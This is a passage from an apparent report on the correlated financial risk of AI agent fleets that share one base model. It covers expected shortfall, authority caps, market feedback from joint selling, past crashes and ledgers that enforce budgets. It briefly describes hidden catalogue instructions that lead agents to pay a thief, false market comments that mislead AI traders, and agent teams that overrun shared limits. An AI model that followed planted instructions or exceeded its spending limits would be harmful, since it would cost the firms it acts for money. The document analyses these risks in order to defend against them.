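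Acerbi and Tasche, in *Expected Shortfall*, consider this failure so serious that they would not call value at risk a risk measure. Bank regulators still use it for some losses. In *Internal models approach*, the Basel Committee requires expected shortfall at 97.5% for trading losses from price changes but keeps value at risk, at 99.9%, for losses from defaults.

Nagaraj and Lee show how the choice between value at risk and expected shortfall could change a decision about agents. In their simulated customer-service sessions, value at risk at 99% was about $17,000 without extra controls, and expected shortfall was about $166,000. As they strengthened review and the ability to reverse actions, value at risk fell below the firm's limit of $2,500. Expected shortfall stayed above the limit because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 each still went through. A firm that used value at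 risk would have approved agents it should have rejected.

Expected shortfall is better for comparing fleets or tracking one fleet over time, but it does not replace the tolerance for a single fault. If the retailer lowered total authority only until expected shortfall at 98% fell to $2 million, total authority would still be $8 million. A fault would then cost $2.4 million, more than the owners said they could bear.

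### The floor under a large fleet's risk

The shared part of a fleet's error does not shrink as the fleet grows. Theorem 2.4 in Nagaraj and Lee extends this result from variance to expected shortfall. The theorem divides each agent's loss into two parts. The first comes from a shared fault that occurs with probability p and then adds an average of D to each agent's loss. The second is specific to the agent, averages μ, and is unrelated to the fault or to other agents' losses.

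In a large fleet, the agents' own losses average out to μ, so the average loss per agent is close to μ in ordinary periods and D + μ when the fault occurs.

Let w be the share of worst cases that expected shortfall covers, such as 5%. If p is no larger than w, those cases include every period with the fault and enough ordinary periods to make up the rest. Their average is

[p(D + μ) + (w − p)μ] / w = Dp/w + μ

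The ordinary expected loss is Dp + μ. Since w is less than 1, expected shortfall is higher by Dp(1/w − 1). This difference does not depend on the number of agents, so adding agents cannot remove it. If p is zero, only μ remains and the risk averages out.

Nagaraj and Lee complete the proof by showing that a finite fleet's expected shortfall approaches this value as the fleet grows. They use the fact that if two losses differ by some amount on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most that amount divided by w. The fleet's average loss approaches the two-valued loss above, so its expected shortfall approaches that of the two-valued loss.

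In the paper's illustration, D is 1, μ is 0.15, p is 3% and w is 5%. The floor is 0.03/0.05 + 0.15, or 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18. In its simulations of fleets of up to 2,048 agents, the result settled at 0.752.

The theorem gives the same answer for the retailer as the direct calculation. The fault costs 60% of the agents $10,000 each, an average of $6,000 per agent, and the agents have no other losses. The floor at 98% is therefore $6,000 × (1/60)/0.02, or $5,000 per agent, and $5 million for the fleet. If the retailer doubled its fleet and kept the same limit per agent, the figure per agent would stay at $5,000 and the total would double.

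The theorem assumes that a shared fault exists, so it cannot show that real fleets have one or how often it occurs. It also makes very rare faults look almost harmless. If p in the illustration fell from 3% to 0.1%, the floor would be 0.17 and the expected loss 0.151, but the loss when the fault occurred would still be 1.15 per agent.

### Does a fleet on one model earn any diversification credit?

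Diversification credit is the reduction in required reserves that a firm can claim because separate risks partly cancel. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service agents, a fleet on one base model earned some of this credit, although they write that such a fleet "earns zero diversification credit". Leaving out the irreversible transfers, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover losses in 99% of cases. A fleet of 256 agents on one model needed $782 per agent, which is 65% less. When the agents' failures were unrelated, the fleet needed $153 per agent, or 93% less than a single agent.

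The credit would be zero only if the agents' losses always rose and fell together, in which case each of the 256 agents would need the full $2,245. The simulation assumes a much weaker connection. It gives each agent a random score that combines a part shared by all agents with a part of its own, and an attack succeeds against agents whose scores fall in the lowest 3%. The correlation between any two agents' scores is 0.55. If an attack succeeds against one agent, the chance that it also succeeds against a given other agent is only about 23%.

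The $782 follows from the same settings. When the shared part of the score is at its 1-in-100 worst level, attacks succeed against about 41% of the fleet at once. The expected loss per agent is $59, nearly all of it from attacks that succeed 3% of the time, so each successful attack costs roughly $1,900. Multiplying $1,900 by 41% gives a loss of about $780 per agent.

So a fleet on one model can get some credit, but the credit stops growing as the firm adds agents. If failures were unrelated, the reserve per agent would keep falling towards the expected loss of $59, but on a shared model it stays near $780.

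The retailer's fleet also earns some credit. At a level of 99.9%, a single agent needs a reserve of $10,000. A thousand agents with independent errors need only $210 each. With the shared fault, they need $6,000 each, a credit of 40%, because the fault does not affect 40% of the agents. The credit therefore depends entirely on the estimate that the fault misleads 60% of them. Nagaraj and Lee write that the credit would be zero if the fault misled every agent.

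Banks face a similar doubt about how far their risks cancel out, and the Basel Committee lets them count only part of the benefit. A bank calculates its expected shortfall once for all its trading risks together, then separately for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads, and adds up the separate results. Its capital requirement is based on the average of the two figures. The same rule would set the reserve for the simulated fleet halfway between $782 and $2,245, at about $1,500 per agent. The equal weights are a convention, but they protect a firm that has underestimated the correlation.

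### When nobody knows how likely the fault is

The retailer's fault had an assumed probability of 1/60 a month. A real firm would not know this probability and could not get it by watching its fleet. The table shows how a cap based on expected shortfall changes with the probability if the fault still misleads 60% of agents and the retailer still recovers half the money.

| How often the fault occurs on average | Chance of two years without it | Expected shortfall at 98%, with $20 million of authority | Authority that keeps expected shortfall at $2 million |
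|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2.5 years | 44% | $6 million | $6.7 million |
| Every 5 years | 67% | $5 million | $8 million |
| Every 10 years | 82% | $2.5 million | $16 million |
| Every 50 years | 96% | $0.5 million | $20 million, so no cut |

Two years without a fault would be unsurprising in any of these cases, yet the authority the retailer could safely grant varies by a factor of three. To be 95% confident that the fault occurs less often than once every five years, the retailer would need about 15 years without one. It would have replaced its base model many times by then, and an old model's record is weak evidence about a new one.

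Banks have the same difficulty with defaults, despite their much longer records. The Basel Committee accepts that the normal methods of comparing forecasts with results cannot validate a model of losses that have a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in a year. It requires banks to rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analysis and scenarios that go beyond past events. It also forbids them to assume a default probability below 0.03% for any borrower.

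Insurers have even less information for estimating losses from AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers together. Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but they have an outside cause, and insurers can use wind speed to predict the damage. Insurers have no comparable measure for a fault in a base model.

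Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem and do not claim to solve it. They propose measuring how exposed the fleet would be in a defined bad state, as some measures of bank risk do, instead of predicting faults. This is good advice, but they do not follow it in their theorem, where the floor of Dp/w + μ still contains p. Firms need a method that works without p, or at least one that shows how much its result depends on p.

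#### Assumed scenarios

One option is to list specific faults and calculate what each would cost. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* similarly requires every syndicate that sells insurance in the Lloyd's market in London to estimate its losses from the same list of events, including a Japanese earthquake, two Atlantic windstorms in a row and cyber risks. Under guidelines for 2026, Lloyd's caps a syndicate's loss in most scenarios at a percentage of its capital plus forecast profit. The cap is 80% for the loss before reinsurance and 30% for the loss after it. Both caps apply to the loss if the event happens, however unlikely the event is.

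*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists events that could hit many users of AI together, including the sudden withdrawal of a popular model, a vulnerability common to many agents and a court ruling that expands liability. The retailer might use these three scenarios:

- A false report of a shortage misleads 60% of the agents, and the retailer recovers half the money. The cap is $6.7 million.
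- A bad model update misleads every agent, and the retailer again recovers half. The cap is $4 million.
- Hidden instructions in a supplier's catalogue lead 84% of the agents to pay a thief, and the retailer recovers nothing. The cap is $2.4 million.

The retailer should adopt the lowest figure, $2.4 million, unless it can make the theft less damaging, for example by letting agents pay only approved suppliers. Scenarios help identify such remedies, but they cover only what someone has thought of, and a manager who wants a high cap has a reason to leave out the worst ones. Lloyd's reduces this temptation by making its main list compulsory. A company could have someone outside the team that runs the agents write the list.

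A spending cap also does not reduce the loss in some scenarios. For example, if the provider withdraws the model, the agents stop ordering and the retailer runs out of stock.

#### Sensitivity tables

This sensitivity table shows the cap that keeps the retailer's loss from a single fault at $2 million. It covers a range of inputs so that the cap doesn't depend on one guess.

| Share of agents misled | Half recovered | A quarter recovered | Nothing recovered |
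|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6.7 million | $4.4 million | $3.3 million |
| 84% | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 100% | $4 million | $2.7 million | $2 million |

The table shows where better information would be worth paying for. If tests established that the retailer could recover half its money even when every agent erred, it could double the cap from $2 million to $4 million. But a board that sees a range from $2 million to $6.7 million may pick the figure that lets the business grow, so it should decide beforehand what evidence would justify a cap above $2 million.

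#### A cap on the loss once the fault has happened

The cap assumes that the fault has happened and limits the damage, so the cap formula and the table above leave out the fault's probability. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, takes this approach to disruptions such as computer failures. In its supervisory statement, the regulator tells firms to assume that a disruption will occur and to ignore the disruption's cause and probability when they decide how much they can tolerate. The tolerance applies to a single disruption, however often disruptions are likely to happen.

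The statement also describes how to find the tolerance. A firm imagines that a service is down for some time and asks whether this would threaten its safety. If not, it considers longer periods until one would. The retailer's owners could arrive at $2 million the same way, by considering larger losses until one would stop the company from paying its staff or lenders. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to consider services that could fail together because they share resources. If the retailer also had customer-service agents on the same base model, the $2 million would have to cover both fleets.

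This method still needs the share of agents misled and the recovery rate, but a firm can test these without waiting for a disaster. It can give a thousand copies the same false report in a test environment and count how many place orders. It would have to wait for real faults to learn how often they occur. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank must use the maximum possible loss for a risk it cannot model if it cannot produce a stress scenario that its supervisor accepts. If the retailer lacks evidence, the same rule would have it assume that the fault misleads every agent and that the retailer recovers nothing. The cap then equals the tolerance, $2 million, which is a tenth of the original authority.

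Setting the cap without considering how likely a fault is can waste money. A retailer that gives up $18 million of useful authority because of a fault that might occur once in 500 years may lose more in missed sales than it saves. This is a fair criticism of the strict default and a reason to test the fleet and earn a higher cap. It is a weaker reason to use an estimated probability, because the retailer cannot tell a fault that occurs once in 500 years from one that occurs once in ten years.

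Probability still matters for deciding whether to run the fleet. A fault that costs $2 million every five years costs $400,000 a year on average, which the agents may easily earn back. The same fault every five months would cost $4.8 million a year. But a fault that frequent would soon appear in the retailer's records, since the chance of two years without one is less than 1%. The retailer can therefore use its records to judge the common faults and the cap to limit losses from the rare ones.

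## Allowing for the fleet's effect on market prices

So far, the calculations have assumed that agents do not change the prices they trade at. That is reasonable for a retailer that buys a small fraction of what its suppliers sell. But a fleet that trades shares or bonds can push down the price of whatever it sells, and every agent then receives the lower price. The fleet's exposure can therefore be far larger than the sum of its agents' exposures.

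### How joint selling feeds on itself

A hypothetical investment firm has 1,000 agents that each hold $1 million of the same company's shares. Every $100 million of sales lowers the share price by 1%. An agent that sells its $1 million alone lowers the price by 0.01% and receives on average 0.005% less than the starting price, which costs it $50. For all 1,000 agents, these separate costs total $50,000. But if a false news story leads all the agents to sell at once, the price falls by 10% and they receive on average 5% less than the starting price. The fleet then loses $50 million, a thousand times the total of the separate costs.

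The loss can grow further if the agents sell because the price has fallen, as many risk rules require. For example, if the agents together sell $50 million of shares for each 1% fall, bad news that lowers the price by 4% would lead them to sell $200 million of shares, which can lower the price further.

1. The agents sell $200 million, which lowers the price by another 2%.
2. They respond to that fall by selling $100 million, which lowers it by another 1%.
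3. They sell $50 million more, and the price drops by another 0.5%.

Each round is half the size of the one before. The price ends up 8% below where it started, and the agents have sold $400 million of shares. A risk report that multiplied the fleet's holdings by the original 4% fall would show a loss of $40 million, but the actual loss is $72 million. Even if the price later recovers completely, the firm will have lost $24 million on the shares it sold.

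Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a general formula for this feedback:

Total fall = original fall / (1 − κ)

Here κ is the further percentage fall that the agents' selling causes after each 1% fall. In the example κ is 0.5, so the total fall is twice the initial one. κ increases with the number of agents that follow the rule, the amount each one sells and the effect of each sale on the price. If κ reaches 1, the rounds of selling never get smaller. The table shows what the same bad news would cost fleets of different sizes.

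| Agents | Holdings times 4% | Total fall in price | Shares sold | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $20 million | 5.3% | $133 million | $26 million |
| 1,000 | $40 million | 8% | $400 million | $72 million |
| 1,600 | $64 million | 20% | $1.6 billion (everything) | $192 million |

If the firm could bear a loss of $40 million, it could run all 1,000 agents under the simple calculation, but only about 690 with the feedback included.

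The firm would also underestimate the loss if it considered only its own agents. Suppose the 1,000 agents belonged to ten firms with 100 each. Each firm would calculate a κ of 0.05 and expect a fall of 4.2%, but the price would still fall by 8%.

The example assumes that selling twice as much moves the price twice as far. Kohli's main simulations instead use a square-root rule from research on trading costs, under which selling four times as much moves the price twice as far. If all 1,000 agents sold at once under this rule, each would lose about 32 times as much as it would by selling alone, compared with 1,000 times under the example's assumption. Rounds of selling would also tend to fade sooner.

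### The crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010

Three well-documented market crashes show how common rules can lead to joint selling. None involved language models.

#### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy of selling shares as the market fell, to stop a fund's losses near a chosen floor. In the version Kohli analyses, the fund holds shares worth a fixed multiple of its cushion, the amount by which its wealth exceeds the floor. With a multiple of three, a 1% fall in share prices lowers the fund's target holding by 3%. Its shares have already lost 1% of their value, so it sells another 2%.

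In October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 31% in four trading days. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) had access to the exchanges' transaction data. It concluded that a high trade deficit and a tax proposal started the decline, and that the first losses set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. On 19 October, portfolio insurers sold stock index futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of futures volume excluding market makers.

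The task force estimated that the insurers' formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the few days of the crash, far more than the insurers managed to sell on 19 October. Each fund had adopted a strategy that could work only if others bought when it needed to sell. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity". Only 3% of all shares changed hands during the crash, but US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. A firm therefore cannot assume that a fleet is harmless just because it trades a small part of the market.

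The rules were also predictable, so other investors expected the insurers to sell and sold first, which caused the insurers to sell more. Outsiders who learned how a common base model reacts to losses could trade ahead of its agents in the same way.

#### Quantitative funds in 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered record losses. They had balanced their bets on rising shares with bets on falling ones, so that movements in the whole market would not affect them much. Some of the most successful lost 5% to 30% for the month to date. The funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, when the stock market moved relatively little.

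Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. It bought the previous day's losers and sold its winners, and it suffered similar losses that week. They suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments, and that this hurt funds with similar holdings, which then sold too. On this account, funds lost the most when their portfolios overlapped most with that of the first seller.

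Prices recovered much of their loss on 10 August, but funds that had already sold missed part of the rebound. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to study how easily investors could buy and sell that week. They found signs that market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, had put less money at risk from 8 August. If so, the same sales would have moved prices further than usual. Khandani and Lo call both accounts tentative because their evidence is indirect.

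The funds could fail together without reacting to the same news, because similar methods had given them similar portfolios and one fund's sales lowered the value of what the others held. Agents that share a base model could create the same kind of overlap between different firms' portfolios, and a firm that watched only a stock index would not notice it.

#### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared (CNNMoney, 2010). US regulators traced the crash to one investor's automated order to sell 75,000 stock index futures. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

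That limit was less cautious than it looks, because it depended on volume that the selling itself helped to raise. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, first bought about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm they sold about 2,000 of them, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Such trades add to volume without adding lasting buyers, and the program sold faster as volume rose.

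Using records of individual trades, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. A crash can therefore happen while programs behave much as usual. A firm that limits its fleet to a share of trading volume should base the limit on normal volume, such as the past month's average, because volume can rise in a panic and loosen a limit based on current volume.

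### AI traders with true and false information

Joint trading can also make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues measured how similarly different models trade, then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. In each run, all the AI traders used the same model, and the other traders bought and sold at random. The AI traders saw an estimate of the true value, recent prices, and their own cash and holdings.

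For all three models tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), the average gap between price and true value shrank steadily as AI traders replaced random ones. In markets with only AI traders, the gap averaged between 1.3 and 2.1, and it was smallest for the model that traded most heavily on a given mispricing. When the agents' shared estimate was sound, acting on it together helped bring prices closer to true value.

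Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same eight comments about the market in each round. When the comments were vague and conflicting, every order the AI traders placed moved the price towards the true value. In other runs, all eight comments contained the false claim that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. In these runs, the average pricing error rose with the share of AI traders. In markets with only AI traders, it reached five to seven times the error in a market with only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, which is worse than choosing between buying and selling at random.

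This is strong evidence that a false story can turn a helpful fleet into a harmful one, but weak evidence about how much damage to expect. The market had one asset, and Ross and colleagues ran each version with false comments only three times. The comments all agreed, were repeated every round and included an instruction, whereas real news usually contains some disagreement. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested. A firm could repeat the experiment with its own agents, varying how many of the eight comments are false, to find out how much disagreement is enough to protect them.

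### Kohli's model of automated wealth management

Kohli simulates a larger market in which AI agents manage money for individual investors. His agents follow formulas and are not language models, but he bases the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models, including the correlation that Ross and colleagues found.

The market consists of 20 large US stocks. Kohli creates each simulated history by joining random stretches of actual returns from 8,312 days between 1990 and 2022. The stretches are about 20 trading days long on average, which preserves how bad days cluster and how stocks fall together in a crisis. The agents' trades then push prices above or below these histories. In the standard version, the agents manage 5% of the market's value.

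Each agent forms opinions about the stocks, chooses a portfolio, applies an automatic risk check and trades. The risk check runs every day, but the agent updates its chosen portfolio only when its client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell shares when recent price swings exceed a set level. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves a client's shareholdings once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

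Kohli measures the damage as "synchronized liquidation at risk", called tail liquidation here. The agents cause the stock index to fall by more than this amount over five days in only 1% of cases. Because tail liquidation is a form of value at risk, it doesn't measure how much larger the falls in those cases are.

#### Growth with adoption

Tail liquidation was 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Doubling the agents' share raised it by just under 40%, roughly what the square-root rule predicts. Kohli also simulated traditional automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail liquidation, because they checked risk daily and traded at once.

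The agents barely changed ordinary measures of risk. The index's annual volatility was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator or firm that monitored only volatility would have missed the problem.

Kohli then replayed seven real crises with the agents added. In 2020, the 20 stocks fell 39.7% from peak to trough. With agents managing 10% of the market, they fell about 8.6 percentage points further. The agents deepened the 1998 crisis by 2.5 points and the 2011 crisis by 1.8. They made the long decline of 2008 slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought again before the market bottomed. Agents with these rules are therefore most dangerous in fast crashes.

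The replays treat the actual returns as what would have happened without automated selling. But Kohli himself cites estimates that up to $2 trillion was already under some form of volatility management, so the real fall in 2020 may already include some of the selling that the simulation adds. Each replay figure also averages only three runs.

#### Why shared opinions mattered less than shared rules

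Kohli found that moving from independent opinions to a single model provider left tail liquidation nearly unchanged, and did not find larger falls in the index when agents had more similar opinions.

Agents that act on an opinion about stocks usually move money from one stock to another. If a thousand agents all prefer Apple to Microsoft, they sell Microsoft and buy Apple. This distorts both prices, but the purchases roughly offset the sales, so the index hardly moves. A risk rule, however, makes an agent sell all its stocks at once and hold cash. Volatility rises for every agent at the same time, so thousands may sell everything on the same day even if they disagree about every stock.

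When agents held strong opinions, sharing them even reduced tail liquidation, from 2.05% with independent opinions to 1.44% with a single provider. Kohli attributes this to the square-root rule, under which the price effect is the square root of the net amount bought or sold. Suppose agents sell 100 units of each of two stocks. With no earlier imbalance, each price falls by √100, or 10. If shared opinions had already led the agents to buy 200 units of the first stock and sell 200 of the second, the same sales would lower the first price from √200 above normal to √100 above it, a fall of 4.1. They would lower the second from √200 below normal to √300 below it, a fall of 3.2. The average fall would be 3.7 instead of 10. When Kohli replaced the square-root rule with a proportional one, the benefit was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

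Shared opinions can still cause market-wide selling if they concern the whole market. When Kohli gave every agent the same falsely pessimistic view for five days, the index fell by about 1.2%. This agrees with Ross and colleagues' experiment, where the false comments were about the value of the only asset. The finding that shared rules matter more therefore applies to everyday differences of opinion about stocks, not to false stories about the whole market. The damage from an error at a single provider grew with that provider's share of the agents.

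Kohli also tested which measurements would have warned of large falls. He created 240 markets with random settings and used data from the first half of each to predict tail liquidation in the second half. The concentration of model providers had no predictive value, and the agents' share of the market explained 23% of the variation. An index that combined the size of swings in the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%. Adding the feedback factor 1/(1 − κ) did not improve the prediction, because κ was usually small. In most of the markets, the harm came mainly from many agents selling at once rather than from repeated rounds of further selling.

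#### The remedies

Kohli compared remedies by running the same market histories, clients and opinions with and without each one. The table shows the main results when the agents managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| Much more personalised opinions | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% |
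| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Participation breaker | −35% |
| Varied risk rules | −52% |
| Trades over five days, breaker and varied rules together | −63% |

Under varied risk rules, agents have different volatility targets and loss-cutting thresholds, and they measure volatility over different periods. Every client still has a risk limit, but the agents no longer reach their limits on the same day. Adding random changes to the agents' opinions did more harm than good. The agents traded far more often, which cost clients up to 2.3% a year, and they still shared the same risk rules.

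A participation breaker slows or stops a group's trading when its share of market volume passes a threshold. In the version in the table, agents that try to trade more than 20% of a day's volume may trade only 10%. If a stock normally trades $500 million a day and the agents try to sell $150 million, they can sell only $50 million that day. Kohli's model uses a fixed normal volume, so the limit does not rise with actual volume, as the 2010 selling program's did.

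Used alone, this breaker restricted trading on about 15% of days. A stricter one cut tail liquidation by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of days. With the other two remedies in place, the standard breaker was needed on only 0.7% of days. It makes sense to vary the rules and spread out trades first, and keep the breaker for emergencies.

The best remedy depends on the type of risk rule. In markets where all agents had volatility targets, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65%, and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. Selling more slowly does not change the volatility that every agent sees, so they all still decide to sell. In markets where all agents had drawdown controls, spreading trades cut tail liquidation by 34%, and varying the rules had no measurable effect. These agents already reached their thresholds at different times because their clients held different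 proportions of shares, but each then sold a large amount at once. Kohli's simplified theory, taken at face value, suggested the opposite remedy for each type of rule, so firms should test remedies in a detailed simulation before relying on a formula.

The combined remedy cut tail liquidation by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. It also reduced the extra fall in the replay of 2020 from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, although that estimate is very uncertain. Kohli detected no harm to clients, but his clients had not borrowed money and could take five days to sell. A hedge fund that must repay its lenders the same day, as some may have had to in 2007, cannot spread its sales over several days.

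Kohli's simulations may also understate the danger. They include only large stocks, which are easier to sell than most bonds or shares in small companies, and no outsiders who trade ahead of the agents. However, they also leave out bargain hunters, who could soften a fall. In one test, Kohli made buyers withdraw more strongly when the market was under stress, and the agents' effect on prices grew without limit in one of three runs. With the combined remedy, all three runs stayed stable.

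### A theory in which shared signals matter more

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, reach a different conclusion about similar opinions. Their theory depends on performative prediction, which means that a prediction helps to make itself true. Suppose AI traders share a mistaken belief that a company is in trouble and sell its shares. The lower price makes it harder for the company to borrow, so it really does become less valuable. Developers then retrain the models on data that include the fall, which makes the models more pessimistic. The paper expresses the strength of this loop as

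r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly a mistaken price changes the company's true value, and λ′ is the effect of trading on the price. Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). From their estimates, Meng and Chen calculate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

The factor has the same form as Kohli's 1/(1 − κ), but the two theories describe different loops. Kohli's loop runs through risk rules and works even if the company's true value never changes. In Meng and Chen's theory, r is zero if prices do not affect true value, and shared signals would then make prices more volatile without multiplying extreme losses. If Meng and Chen are right about the loop, a firm would need to make its agents' signals more varied, but doing so had almost no effect on index falls in Kohli's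 simulations.

Their claim that the danger accelerates as more investors use AI is not well supported. They say this happens because λ′ falls and the market loses depth. But they also define λ as the inverse of market depth, so a lower value should mean a deeper market, in which sales move prices less. In Kohli's formula, that weakens the feedback. The idea that prices can change a company's real value is plausible without this claim.

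AI traders might also destabilise a market without making any mistake. Goldstein (2026) describes research in which AI speculators learn to drive a price up together and then sell together at a profit, which ends in a crash. Varied risk rules would not necessarily prevent this, because the agents gain from coordinating. However, in *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that language models deciding whether to withdraw money from a simulated fund held differing beliefs, which weakened their coordination. How much agents act together therefore depends on the type of AI and the decision it faces.

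### Evidence from live markets

None of these studies traces a fall in a real market to agents that share a base model. Kohli writes that large-scale data on trading by AI agents do not yet exist. He cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Most of these people may still place their own trades, so the survey does not show how much money agents control.

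Meng and Chen provide the most direct evidence from real portfolios. They compared the holdings that large US investment managers report to regulators every quarter. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, the average similarity between two managers rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2017–2022, with a jump to 0.131 in mid-2020. The overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

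Portfolios became more alike as AI use grew, but the comparison does not prove that AI was the cause. The growth of a few huge technology companies could have had the same effect, since many managers hold them. Quarterly reports also cannot show whether managers sold in the same minute. Meng and Chen did not have records of individual trades, so their figures on price movements within a day come from their model.

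Meng and Chen also mention two recent price moves. Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12.4% in one day in August 2024 after a modest change in interest rates, and the share price of the ride-hailing company Lyft rose by 67% almost instantly because of a typing error. In the Lyft case, a false figure moved a real price, much like the false comments in Ross and colleagues' experiment. Meng and Chen do not establish what part AI played in either case.

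Firms can learn more from their own records of how far prices move when their agents trade. But most of those records come from calm days, and buyers may withdraw in a crisis, as market makers seem to have done in 2007. A firm should therefore repeat its calculation with a larger price effect. If each sale by the 1,000 agents in the first example moved the price twice as far, κ would rise from 0.5 to 1. The same 4% fall would then lead the agents to sell all their shares, and the price would end up 24% lower.

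## Enforcing the cap and testing that it holds

A cap works only if software refuses any action that would exceed it. In the invoice example, the company caps unverified payments at $500,000 in total. Having each agent check a running total before paying works when few agents pay at once, but fails when hundreds try to pay at the same moment, which a shared fault can cause.

### How a shared budget works

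A safer design puts a ledger between the agents and the bank. The ledger is an ordinary program that records how much of the cap is left. An agent with an invoice for up to $5,000 goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the ledger to reserve $5,000.
2. The ledger checks whether $5,000 is left and, if so, subtracts it immediately. Otherwise it refuses.
3. The bank connection makes the payment only if the agent has a reservation.
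4. If the payment comes to $4,200, the ledger releases the other $800. If the payment never left, it releases the full $5,000.
5. Once a person has confirmed that the payment was correct, the ledger releases the $4,200 too.

The second step has to be atomic, meaning no other request can come between the check and the subtraction. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) compares this kind of ledger to the escrow method, a database technique from 1986 for transactions that draw on a limited quantity. The table shows what happens when the step isn't atomic, $6,000 is left, and two agents each want to pay $5,000.

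| Order of events | Agents check a running total | Agents reserve first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sees that $6,000 is left | A reserves $5,000, which leaves $1,000 |
| 2 | B sees that $6,000 is left | B asks for $5,000 and the ledger refuses |
| 3 | A pays $5,000 | A pays $5,000 |
| 4 | B pays $5,000 | B waits |
| Result | $4,000 over the cap | $1,000 under the cap |

A delayed count makes the overshoot much larger. Suppose the agents make 20 payments a second, each of $5,000, and the running total is ten seconds out of date. They reach the $500,000 cap after five seconds but stop only when the total shows it, ten seconds later. By then they have paid $1.5 million. An earlier warning level would not help, because the total still shows zero when the fleet passes the cap.

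Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested whether agents would keep to a shared limit if they could see it. Teams of three agents shared 20 command runs for a programming task. They exceeded the limit in all five trials without a live count, and in four of five with one. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per version is a small sample, but the same problem can arise with any shared limit. If two agents may each use 6 units from a total of 10, each request is valid by itself, but together they exceed the limit.

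In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found the same weakness in agents that spend money on calls to AI models. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public reports about 21 software projects. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is. In Khan's test, agents that shared an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent with three designs that prevented two agents from using the same money, including a simple lock on the counter.

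An agent that doesn't know the price in advance may reserve far more than it spends. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what the calls cost. At that rate, a cap of $500,000 would be full when actual spending in progress was only about $100,000. A method that learned from earlier calls reserved about twice the cost. An exact count came close to the true cost but added between one and two seconds to each call. Payment agents mostly avoid this problem because the amount is on the invoice.

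The ledger also has to handle lost messages. If the bank's reply never arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through, and releasing the reservation could let the fleet spend the reserved amount twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that releases a reservation only if it is certain that the action never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. An agent that gets no reply may also send the payment again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give each operation a unique key so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Their design stayed within budget in tests with crashes, duplicates and actions that finished late.

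When one agent passes work to another, a further rule is needed to stop both from spending the same allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, deducts the second agent's allowance from the first's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by assigning a negative one to another agent. The next version fixed this, but the mistake shows why a firm has to test the ledger as well as the agents.

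None of this helps if an agent can pay without a reservation in the ledger, so the agents should not have the bank login.

A single ledger also stops the whole fleet if it breaks down. Heng instead proposes dividing the budget into quotas beforehand. Four departments could each have $125,000 and keep their own count, so the total could never exceed $500,000. But one department may run out while another still has budget left.

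### What happens at the limit

The ledger can respond in several ways as the total approaches the cap.

| Response | How it works | Main weakness |
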